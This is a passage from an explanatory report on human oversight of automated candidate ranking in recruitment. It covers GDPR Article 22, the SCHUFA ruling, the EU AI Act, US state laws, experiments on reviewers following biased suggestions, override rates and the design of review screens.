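An employer could also read every application but spend less time on the lower-ranked ones. Five minutes for each of the top 100 and two minutes for each of the rest comes to about 38 hours, less than half the time needed to spend five minutes on each. Whether two minutes is enough would depend on the application form and on how the reviewer uses the time. The objection is therefore right about long CVs and large numbers of applications, but much weaker where the employer has asked for a few short answers relevant to the job.

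### The EU: when the score is the decision

The EU has kept the older approach. Under Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must at least offer human intervention, listen to the applicant's view and let them contest the decision.

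The contract exception may be wider than it sounds. In guidelines revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities gave the example of a business with tens of thousands of applications, which might need automated sifting to produce a shortlist. The example doesn't clearly cover an employer with 300 applications.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to argue that a score is only advice with its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

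The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted, the woman would have had to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would not have had to give her one.

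Hiring fits this reasoning fairly well. If a low rank leads to rejection in almost every case, the employer is drawing strongly on the rank, no matter who formally rejects the candidate. But SCHUFA scored people on its own account, whereas a software vendor often processes applications on the employer's behalf, in which case the decision would probably belong to the employer. The Court also gave no percentage for "strongly", so an employer whose managers often reject high scorers and choose low ones would have a reasonable defence.

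The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, announced on 11 November 2026 that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will cover automated decisions in recruitment, including candidate screening tools. National authorities join voluntarily and have not yet published their method. Privacy Track advises employers to prepare evidence of what reviewers do, such as how often they depart from a recommendation and how long they spend reviewing. It also warns that hiding low-ranked candidates from the default view can exclude them without any formal rejection. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

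### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classes software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Article 14 mainly concerns how these systems are designed. The provider, the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it.

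Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the provider's instructions, to monitor how the system works and to keep its logs for at least six months. The employer must also tell candidates that it is using such a system to make or assist decisions about them.

Neither article requires a reviewer to open every file. An employer could satisfy much of both with a clear display, a working override button and a well-trained manager, and still leave 900 applications unread. The employer would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies alongside the AI Act. Article 22 already binds employers, but lawmakers have postponed the AI Act duties for recruitment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

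### Twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a useful check on designs that look compliant. TechDispatch's *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) identifies twelve assumptions that organisations tend to make and shouldn't:

- About the technology, they assume that the system will only meet the conditions it was designed for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.
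- About people working with it, they assume that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a supervised system makes no automated decisions, that the supervisor has authority to decide, that people and machines together do better, that the supervisor has a workable way to override, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for the system's faults.
- About the people themselves, they assume that supervisors know what to do, are able to do it, and have "fitting intentions".

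The assumption about unusual cases matters a good deal for ranking. An applicant with an unusual career may be just the person a reviewer should see, but a ranking system will normally give that applicant a low score, with no sign that the score is unreliable.

Poland's employment service is a clear example of the point about authority. Between 2014 and 2019, it used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An employer recreates this arrangement if it gives a manager an override button but requires the manager to justify every use of it.

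TechDispatch recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and set up oversight accordingly. This is practical advice, and the Supervisor expressly offers no legal interpretation. Some of the examples are weakly supported. Police in Durham, for example, used a tool to assess the risk of reoffending, but the evidence that officers deferred to it consists largely of observers' concerns. Experiments provide stronger evidence that reviewers follow suggestions.

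### The United States

No general US law gives a job applicant the right to a human decision. Discrimination law mainly covers how an employer treats applicants and how its methods affect protected groups, so human review matters less than in Europe. But some state and city rules depend on how much a tool contributes to the decision.

*Mobley v. Workday*, the age discrimination case mentioned earlier, shows the difference. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and the judge thought this timing made it plausible that no person was involved. In July 2024 she let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

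The preliminary order of May 2025 allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join. In July 2025 the judge confirmed that this group includes people scored by HiredScore, the product that gives A to D grades. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates, but they mean that a vendor can't get such a case dismissed at the start just by showing that its customers made the final decisions.

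New York City's Local Law 144 applies to hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, and a tool qualifies in any of three situations:

1. The employer relies on the score, ranking or other output alone.
2. The output counts for more than any other single criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

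An employer with a covered tool must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city. The law doesn't require it to read their applications. If managers read only 100 of 1,000 applications, the rank alone decided the outcome for the other 900, even if, as the employer might say, the managers weighed the score lightly against experience and education in the ones they read.

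California has two sets of rules. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover automated systems that make employment decisions or help a person make them, so human review does not exempt an employer. The regulations confirm that discrimination law applies and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

The state's privacy regulations are closer to the UK test. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A decision counts as human only if the person making it knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that do not meet this standard must give notice, explain their use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

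Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including hiring, even if a person makes the final choice. Applicants who are turned down get an explanation and, within limits, a chance to ask for human review.

### One unread list under each set of rules

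Suppose an employer shows its manager all 1,000 applicants in ranked order. The manager may open any application and choose any applicant, but reads only the first 100 and rejects the other 900 together. The UK answer below follows closely from the ICO's red, amber and green case. The other answers are inferences from the rules, since no court or regulator mentioned here has decided a case with exactly these facts.

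| Rules | How they would probably treat the 900 rejections | What the employer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Solely automated, despite full access to the files | Consider each applicant, or provide the four safeguards |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, because the rank decided the outcome | Consider each applicant, or fit an exception and provide any safeguards it requires |
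| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No breach merely because files went unread | From December 2027, use a system built for oversight and assign competent people with real authority |
| US federal discrimination law | Open to challenge whether or not a person read the files | Avoid unlawful discrimination; the vendor may also face a claim |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Substantially assisted by the tool, as nothing but rank counted | Obtain a bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates |
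| California civil rights rules | Covered, as they would be even with full reading | Avoid unlawful discrimination and keep records for four years |
| California privacy rules | Made without human involvement, as nobody analysed the files | From January 2027, give notice, explain on request and offer an opt-out unless an exception applies |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Materially influenced by the tool | From January 2027, explain rejections and offer human review within the law's limits |

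## How often reviewers depart from a suggestion

A reviewer can have full authority to override a ranking, as the UK test requires, and still never use it. Reviewers' rates of departure from a suggestion range from under 1% of cases in a Polish job-centre system to about 45% in two experiments with recruiters and other professionals. Much of this variation comes from what people counted and how different the candidates were, so the percentages mean little without those details.

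### Five résumés in four minutes

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people in the United States to act as recruiters in an online experiment. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the résumés belonged to White men and two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant). Names and club memberships signalled each man's group. The researchers included a fifth, plainly unqualified applicant to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

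The other four were about equally good. A language model wrote eight work histories for each of 16 jobs, 40 people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings. Half of the jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and the other half, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

Participants did the task four times, first without suggestions and then with three sets of simulated suggestions in random order. The even set recommended one candidate from each group. The severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the moderately biased set, the researchers took the level of bias from three real language models. These models ranked résumés by cosine similarity, as the Dutch CV tool does, and put White candidates at the top more often. The direction of the bias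 varied, so some participants saw the same amount of bias against White candidates.

This produced 2,300 sets of choices. The researchers dropped 345 sets in which someone had picked the unqualified applicant. They dropped another 429 because of an error in the simulated suggestions, which left 1,526 sets from 528 people.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose three of the remaining four, so one group always got two places and the other got one. The table gives the researchers' model-based estimates of how often the White candidates got two places, and shows how often the suggestions favoured them.

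| Suggestions | Well-paid jobs: suggestions | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: suggestions | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Even | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
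| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without suggestions, participants chose fairly evenly between the groups, and balanced suggestions made no significant difference. When the suggestions were severely biased, participants gave the favoured group two places in 85% to 91% of scenarios. The system had recommended exactly two people, so participants took both in these scenarios. They left one out in only 9% to 15% of scenarios, and the design made it impossible to leave out both.

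Some of this agreement is due to chance, since a participant who ignored the suggestions would still have picked both recommended candidates about half the time. But the suggestions still had a very large effect. For well-paid jobs, severe bias towards White candidates raised the share of White candidates selected from 49% to 90%, so the suggestions changed the result in at least 41 of every 100 scenarios.

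When the system was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the system's. On average, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, though they may have rejected some suggestions, since departures in opposite directions would cancel out.

When four applicants are equally good and time is short, accepting a recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie, and it does the employer no harm in any single case. The harm builds up over many cases, because the tie keeps breaking the same way. The experiment used equal résumés, so it is good evidence that reviewers won't correct a bias between similar candidates, but it didn't test whether they would pass over a clearly better one.

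### Doubting the system didn't help much

The researchers also tried an implicit association test, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias. It measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, on the theory that people are faster with pairs they already associate. Some participants took this five-minute test before choosing candidates and others afterwards.

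People who took the test first made choices that were about 13% less stereotypical. They favoured Black and Hispanic candidates more often for well-paid jobs, and Asian candidates less often for low-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The result also concerned which groups people preferred for each kind of job, not how closely they followed the suggestions. The test may be worth trying as a reminder about stereotypes, but this is weak evidence that it would protect anyone from a biased ranking.

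After the task, most participants rated the suggestions as good, but even those who rated them as poor had largely followed them. When suggestions for well-paid jobs were severely biased against White candidates, these participants were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without suggestions.

Some participants said that the suggestions were not important to their decisions. Their choices changed by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the usual stereotype, with White candidates recommended for well-paid jobs and the others for low-paid ones, but by 49.3% when the bias was reversed. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias they recognise but miss one they don't expect. That seems plausible, though it comes from an exploratory analysis. Experience of hiring made no clear difference.

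Asking managers whether they rely on the scores is therefore a poor way for an employer to find out, because some participants in this experiment who answered "no" had relied on them heavily.

### Professionals choosing between two applicants

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) found much weaker agreement in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, about half from human resources and half from banking.

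The applicants were real people, but the jobs and loans were fictional. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back in an economic game. The researchers trained software on the results. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

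Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The screen showed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third decided without software. The others also saw grades from either the fair or the generic software. The researchers told them which kind it was and warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended partly on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

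Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the generic software as readily as the fair one, despite the warning.

Most reviewers would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, and those with software earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The software was trained on the same pool of applicants, so its advice was probably better than it would have been for new applicants.

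The generic software skewed professionals' choices even though they agreed with it only weakly. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women over men. The fair software removed this preference, while the generic software turned it into a preference for men. The generic software also skewed choices against Italians. A small but consistent influence can change who gets hired when it is repeated over thousands of decisions.

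Before choosing, each professional had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and these preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without software. Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians, and the fair software did not correct this. A reviewer who departs from a suggestion may be replacing the software's bias with their own.

Several differences may explain why Wilson's participants followed the software's suggestions much more closely than the professionals in the European study did. The European study's applicants differed in visible ways, which gave the professionals reasons to disagree with the software. The professionals had also just written down their own preferences, had money at stake and knew how the software treated gender and nationality. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which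 difference mattered most.

### Trusting people more and following software anyway

A French experiment in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) tested what happens when the advice is wrong. The researchers gave 694 people who screen job applications a job description for a human resources manager and two fictitious résumés. One résumé matched the description, while the other was weaker in experience, education, languages and management skills.

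Some participants got no advice. The others got a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or "HR Predict", fictional software that ranked applicants by how well they matched the job. With each source, some participants got correct advice and others got advice favouring the weaker applicant.

Participants said that they trusted the agency head more, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale. This is often how people answer such questions, and on its own it would suggest that recruiters keep a healthy distance from software. But their choices didn't match it:

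| Advice | Participants who ranked the weaker applicant first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice from the agency head | 40% |
| Wrong advice from software | 55.4% |

About 45% of participants departed from the software's wrong advice, compared with 60% when a person made the same mistake. The 55.4% figure for participants who followed the software overstates its influence, because more than a third preferred the weaker applicant without any advice. The software's error led roughly another 20 in every 100 to choose the weaker applicant.

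Participants also trusted the software's wrong advice almost as much as its correct advice (a difference of 0.13 points), so many may not have noticed that it was wrong. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux do not attribute the whole result to automation bias. A recruiter might reasonably suppose that the software had detected something in the résumé that they had missed. In an exploratory analysis, more experienced recruiters were, if anything, more likely to follow the wrong advice.

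The human and software advice also differed in format. The agency head's advice came as excerpts from phone conversations and the software's as a matching rate, so people may have found a number more persuasive than a quotation. That would matter for rankings, which almost always come with numbers.

### Override rates in Poland and Catalonia

Staff at the Polish employment service are the clearest example of reviewers who could override software but rarely did. The software sorted jobseekers into three groups using 24 pieces of information about each person. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, reports in its article *Poland* that "early statistics" indicated staff overrode the software in just under 1 in 100 cases.

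The article gives no date or case count for these statistics, and the rate could have changed later. The rate is still very low for a decision with real consequences. About 30% of unemployed people fell into the third group, to whom job centres in practice offered little help.

RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used for about 15 years, estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm themselves or become violent. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter the answers, and the software rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 of the 750 people who work with the tool are "validators", who decide whether that rating is right. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a senior official says the validators agree with the software "in 95% of cases, if not more".

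This implies an override rate of at most 5%, but it is one official's estimate, given without a date or a number of cases. It also describes agreement about the risk level rather than about release. The official stressed that a prisoner with a high score may still be released and one with a low score may be kept in, so staff could make release decisions that seem to go against the score far more than 5% of the time without changing this figure.

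### What an override rate can show

A low rate of departure has at least two innocent explanations. The software may be good, or reviewers may have checked its results carefully and agreed. Either could apply to RisCanvi, which Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher of decision-support systems, describes as comparable in accuracy to human experts and well regarded by prison officials.

He also found that the tool tends to be more lenient than those officials. If experts would be stricter on their own, their near-total agreement with the tool may mean that some adjusted their judgement to match it. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy. AlgorithmWatch notes that in data from a 2014 official report, more than four in five of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong, though a later version changed the cut-offs to reduce such errors.

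The innocent explanations don't fit Poland well. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Centres may have wanted changes for reasons other than wrong results, but staff who thought so little of the tool are unlikely to have agreed with 99% of its decisions.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are careful. Suppose software sorts 1,000 people and gets 50 of them wrong. Staff who spotted every error and changed nothing else would have an override rate of 5%. Staff who overrode 50 cases at random would have the same rate but correct only two or three of the errors on average.

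Logs can also miss departures. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, studied the Polish system through interviews, documents and statistics, and found that staff worked around the software without openly correcting it. Staff had to match a jobseeker's description of their main obstacle to work with one of 22 set answers, and an adviser who disliked the likely result could choose a different answer. The log would then show that the adviser agreed with the computer.

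A ranked list adds a problem of its own, because it is unclear what counts as a case. Suppose a manager can interview 20 of 1,000 applicants, and treat the ranking as suggesting the top 20. The manager reads the first 100 files, turns down three of the top 20, and invites three people from positions 21 to 100 instead. An employer could report this in several ways:

| What the employer counts | Departures | Override rate |
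|---|---|---|
| Interview places | 3 out of 20 | 15% |
| Decisions on files that the manager read | 6 out of 100 | 6% |
| Decisions on all applicants | 6 out of 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Decisions on applicants below position 100 | 0 out of 900 | 0% |

All four rates describe the same afternoon's work. The 15% is probably evidence that the manager judged independently at the top of the list, but the ranking determined the outcome for the 900 people at the bottom. An employer that wants to know whether low-scoring applicants have a chance needs the last rate, and should count separately how often managers reject high scorers and how often they choose low scorers.

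The rate at which validators agree with RisCanvi also leaves out anyone who was not assessed. In *A study warns that 80% of prisoners...* (2025), the Catalan newspaper Ara reported that 5,785 of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time.

None of the experiments used a long list of candidates. Wilson's participants compared five résumés, and those in the other two experiments compared applicants in pairs, so every reviewer saw every candidate. A manager with 1,000 applicants can follow the ranking without making any decision, just by not opening the files of low-ranked applicants. Laboratory rates therefore probably overstate how often real reviewers depart from a low score.

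The participants also did not face the consequences of a real hiring decision. Wilson's participants received $8.65 whatever they chose, and the French recruiters judged invented candidates. Even in the European study, a bad choice cost a professional at most a few euros. Nobody had to work with the person they picked or explain a decision to a manager. Real consequences could make reviewers more careful and so more willing to disagree, but the Polish evidence suggests the opposite.

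### Why reviewers go along with the software

According to AlgorithmWatch, Polish staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

Lack of time discourages overrides in particular, because a reviewer can accept a result with a click but has to read the file to find a reason to disagree. Wilson's four-minute limit, about a minute for each qualified résumé, was meant to imitate this pressure. But every participant had the same limit, so the experiment didn't measure how many more departures an extra ten minutes would have produced.

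Fear of blame can stop reviewers from overriding a suggestion even when they have a good reason to. Imagine an adviser who is 70% sure that the software has put a jobseeker in the wrong group. Overriding the result is the better choice for the jobseeker. But if supervisors question only overrides, the adviser who overrides takes a 30% chance of being blamed for a mistake, while accepting the result carries a 70% chance of a mistake that everyone will blame on the computer. An adviser who mainly wants to avoid blame will accept the result, even if they are 95% sure it is wrong.

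Extra paperwork is a likely third reason, though there is less evidence for it. According to an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the Polish rules made it difficult to change a person's category. In hiring, even two minutes spent typing a justification would be a noticeable burden for someone who spends five minutes on a file.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals in the European study add some less obvious reasons. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own sense of fairness. They wanted more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the software's, had turned out well. Without that feedback, reviewers can't tell whether disagreeing with the software leads to better decisions.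 The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the same research, recommends giving decision-makers clear guidelines and data on their own performance.

These are the reasons people were aware of and willing to state. Wilson's participants who called the suggestions unimportant presumably wouldn't have mentioned time or blame, because they didn't think they were following them. Interviews therefore probably explain deliberate agreement better than agreement people don't notice.

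Much of the deliberate kind seems to depend on the workplace. *How Context Matters* (2025), another study of the Polish system, criticises earlier research for focusing on the limits of human thinking, and finds that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee the software. In many local offices the software effectively made the decision, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. All the offices used the same software, so the difference must have come largely from how each office managed its staff.

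## Giving reviewers access to every candidate

An employer can store all 1,000 applications and let its managers open any of them, but this does not make every application easy to reach or ensure that anyone considers the applicant. If the screen lists 25 applicants per page, number 640 is on page 26. Managers can open that file, but it is awkward to reach and almost certainly unread.

All three involve position bias. Reviewers start at the top, every further page takes some effort, and most will have found enough good candidates long before page 26. A better screen can reduce the effort, though reviewers will probably still start at the top.

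*The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) mathematically models a reviewer who gets tired. If the reviewer stops early, a candidate's position in the list determines whether they are evaluated at all. If the reviewer evaluates everyone, position still affects accuracy, so two similar candidates may get different scores. These results follow from assuming that the reviewer tires, so they can't show how large the effect is.

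### How far down the list people choose

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2026), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, measured position bias with 142 people in Europe, recruited online. For each of ten jobs, participants shortlisted either one or three candidates from a list of 10 or 20. For five of the jobs, including driver and warehouse specialist, the researchers wrote profiles of about equal quality. For the other five, including paediatric nurse and front-end developer, they mixed strong candidates with weak ones.

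Other members of the public had rated every profile without seeing the names of candidates, employers or universities. The researchers ordered some lists by these ratings alone. In others, they also moved European or non-European candidates towards the top. The experiment produced more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes.

| What the researchers varied | Share of shortlist places that went to the lower half |
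|---|---|
| Candidates similar, or very different | 31%, or 18% |
| Full details open, or partly behind a click | 27%, or 22% |
| 10 candidates, or 20 | 26%, or 23% |
| Three to choose, or one | 26%, or 23% |
| No mention of AI, or "selected by an AI" | 25%, or 24% |

If position and quality made no difference, the lower half would get 50% of the places. The 18% figure partly reflects quality, because a careful reader should choose mostly from the top of a list that runs from strong to weak. The 31% figure is stronger evidence of position bias, because those candidates were meant to be equally suitable and the lower half should have received nearly half of the places.

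In the closed version, participants saw only a candidate's name, latest job and latest degree, and had to click for the rest. Showing everything without a click raised the lower half's share by five percentage points, even though it made the page longer to scroll through. List length and shortlist length had smaller effects, which fell just short of statistical significance on this measure.

Telling participants that an AI had picked these candidates out of 100 applicants made almost no difference. The order may have influenced participants even without the label, since several recruiters in separate interviews assumed that software had sorted the list.

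A biased order also did more harm when position bias was strong. Putting Europeans near the top then left non-European candidates 41% less likely than Europeans to make the shortlist. When position bias was weak, the gap was 4% and not statistically significant. The researchers formed these two groups afterwards, based on participants' choices, so other differences between the tasks may have contributed. Still, a biased ranking plausibly matters less to people who read past the top.

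Moving non-European candidates up removed the gap but gave them no advantage. Recent migrants, whose profiles included foreign employers and less common job terms, made the shortlist 12% of the time, compared with 18% for non-European candidates who differed from Europeans only in their names. Reviewers who see a candidate may still turn them down for poor reasons.

The 12 recruiters did a shorter version of the task while explaining their thinking. Most worked from top to bottom, and two also worked upwards from the bottom. Some compared later candidates with the first strong one they found. Four said that neither position nor demographic details would affect their choice. One of them insisted on going through every profile, which is reasonable with ten candidates but would be hard with 1,000.

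All the lists in the experiment were short, the profiles were simpler than real CVs, and the percentages came mostly from people who were not recruiters. The effects probably go in the same direction in hiring, but I would not expect the exact percentages to hold.

### What people open before they decide

In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) recorded the clicks of 93 people, nine in ten of them students, on a mock recruitment dashboard. The participants believed an AI had assessed the applicants. For each of two management jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five of ten applicants.

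The opening page showed the ranking of all ten applicants and how well each fitted the job. Clicking on an applicant opened a page about their education, abilities and personality, and a further click opened their conversation with a chatbot. For each job, the researchers had deliberately ranked two applicants too high and one too low. Participants could detect these errors only by opening at least the applicants' individual pages.

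In 31 of the 186 completed tasks, the participant opened no applicant's details, and all 31 selections contained errors. In the other tasks, participants mostly opened the details of applicants near the top of the ranking. In the first task, 36 participants opened the top-ranked applicant's details more often than any other applicant's. If the choices had been spread evenly, each applicant would have been the most opened for about nine participants.

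Among people who opened some details, those who spread their clicks more evenly across candidates made better selections, partly because they opened more second-level pages. Reading the chatbot conversations made no measurable difference. The link between even clicking and better selections was modest, and careful people may both look around more and choose better, so making a careless reviewer click on every candidate might achieve little.

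Participants who had read a warning that the system could make errors opened more details. Others had read that they were responsible for the decision and would have to justify it. Neither message changed how closely searching evenly across candidates was related to good selection.

Malin and colleagues recommend showing candidates unranked or in random order, but they didn't test this, as every participant saw a ranking. With a long list, reviewers would also have to read many more files to find suitable people. In the 1,000-applicant example, the first 100 files would contain about five suitable people in random order, compared with 35 when ranked.

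### Searching beyond the suggestions

Jobindex, a Danish job portal and recruitment agency, keeps its ranking but lets recruiters search beyond it in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, recruiters have also started each job with a list of 100 suggested candidates, which they may use or ignore.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters skipped the list in 21,695 of them, or 37%. On average, they saw short entries for 106 candidates per job, clicked on 24 for more detail and contacted 23. They could reach the whole database but looked at about 0.06% of it per job.

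The researchers compared women's and men's chances of being contacted by using a parity ratio. This is the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted, divided by the share of men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means the chances are equal, and a ratio of 0.8 means a woman is 80% as likely as a man to hear from a recruiter.

| Group of candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Top suggestions, as if contacted automatically | 0.699 |
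| People whom recruiters contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| People whom recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.813 |
| People whom recruiters found by searching after using the list | 0.876 |

The search results hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters weren't simply picking out women's names. The ratio also tended to rise as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. When they skipped the list, the ratio was 0.687 for the candidates they saw and 0.813 for those they contacted.

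Recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so these results do not establish that using the list and then searching makes recruitment fairer. The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, whatever their occupation. Many vacancies for electricians, a category in which 81% of the CVs belong to men, would therefore lower it even if recruiters treated every electrician equally. If recruiters tended to skip the list for such jobs, this could explain some of the gap between 0.813 and 0.876.

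It can't explain the gap between 0.791 and 0.876, because both figures come from the same jobs. But the list came before the searches, so if recruiters had already contacted many of the suitable men on it, their later searches would have found relatively more women.

Jobindex rarely learns who gets hired, so the ratios don't show whether wider searching found better candidates. Jobs with more balanced contacts did not get fewer positive replies, which is mildly reassuring. It is therefore reasonable to keep a search box beside a ranked list, though the study doesn't prove that the combination caused the difference.

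### Designing the screen

The simplest way to keep every candidate accessible is to have one list, with no separate folder or default filter that hides low scorers. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) used a single page of ten candidates because the researchers expected participants to examine more of them if they didn't have to scroll. They didn't test this expectation, but it fits Fabris and colleagues' finding that position bias was slightly weaker with ten candidates than with 20.

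A single list works less well as it grows. At 20 rows per screen, 1,000 applicants fill 50 screens, and continuous scrolling does little to encourage reviewers to reach the end. The list should at least show how many files remain unread and what determines the order. Most of the recruiters whom Fabris and colleagues interviewed guessed that the order reflected years of experience or the number of matching skills, when it reflected an overall rating. A recruiter who wants experience and wrongly assumes the list is sorted by it may stop reading too soon.

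Searching and re-sorting let reviewers reach number 640 without going through the 639 above. A manager who needs someone with a rare certificate can search for it, or sort by a different criterion and see different people at the top. Either gives the manager a better reason to open a low-scoring file than picking one at random. But a search finds only the words that someone types, so a person looking for a "factory operative" may miss an applicant who wrote "line operator", one of the synonyms that Fabris and colleagues gave to recent migrants. After re-sorting, position bias still favours whoever is at the top of the new order.

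Keeping full details open has the most direct experimental support, from the rise of 22% to 27% in the lower half's share. It suits short application forms. But 1,000 ten-page academic CVs would make a list of 10,000 pages, so an employer would need a good summary of each CV. Open details also show names and universities immediately, information that Fabris and colleagues recommend delaying because it can trigger bias.

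Showing the candidates within a tier in random order keeps meaningless differences in score from determining who appears first. Roy and colleagues had language models rank four résumés in all 24 possible orders, and found that identical qualifications could get different results depending on the order. Two candidates a few places apart may therefore be effectively tied. Ordering tied candidates by application date, as Greenhouse does, gives the same people the best positions every time.

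The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies research on behaviour to policy, tested how reading order affects ratings. About 150 online reviewers rated answers from 80 real job applicants on a scale of 1 to 5, each reading in a different random order. The average rating was 3.35, but answers read first averaged 3.52. That gap equalled the difference between 1st and 12th place. Answers also got higher ratings after a poor one and lower ratings after an excellent one.

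Reviewers' ratings moved closer to the group average as they reviewed more answers, at least for the first question, where the typical deviation fell by about 17%. This is the opposite of what the tired-reviewer model predicts, perhaps because short answers are less tiring to review than hundreds of CVs. The organisation had an interest in the result because it had spun out a recruitment platform that randomises the order in this way.

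Randomising works best with several reviewers, each with their own order, so that no candidate is first for all of them. With one reviewer, one candidate still has the advantage of being first. The tier must also be small enough for reviewers to finish. If five of the 15 suitable applicants below the top 100 are at positions 101 to 200, a top tier of 200 contains 40 suitable people. A reviewer who reads only 100 of the 200 applicants in random order will find about 20 suitable people, compared with 35 in ranked order.

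An employer can also reserve some review slots for low-scoring candidates chosen at random. The closest evidence comes from *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), which used application data from a Fortune 500 company to compare two models for choosing whom to interview. A conventional model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An "exploring" model gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were uncertain.

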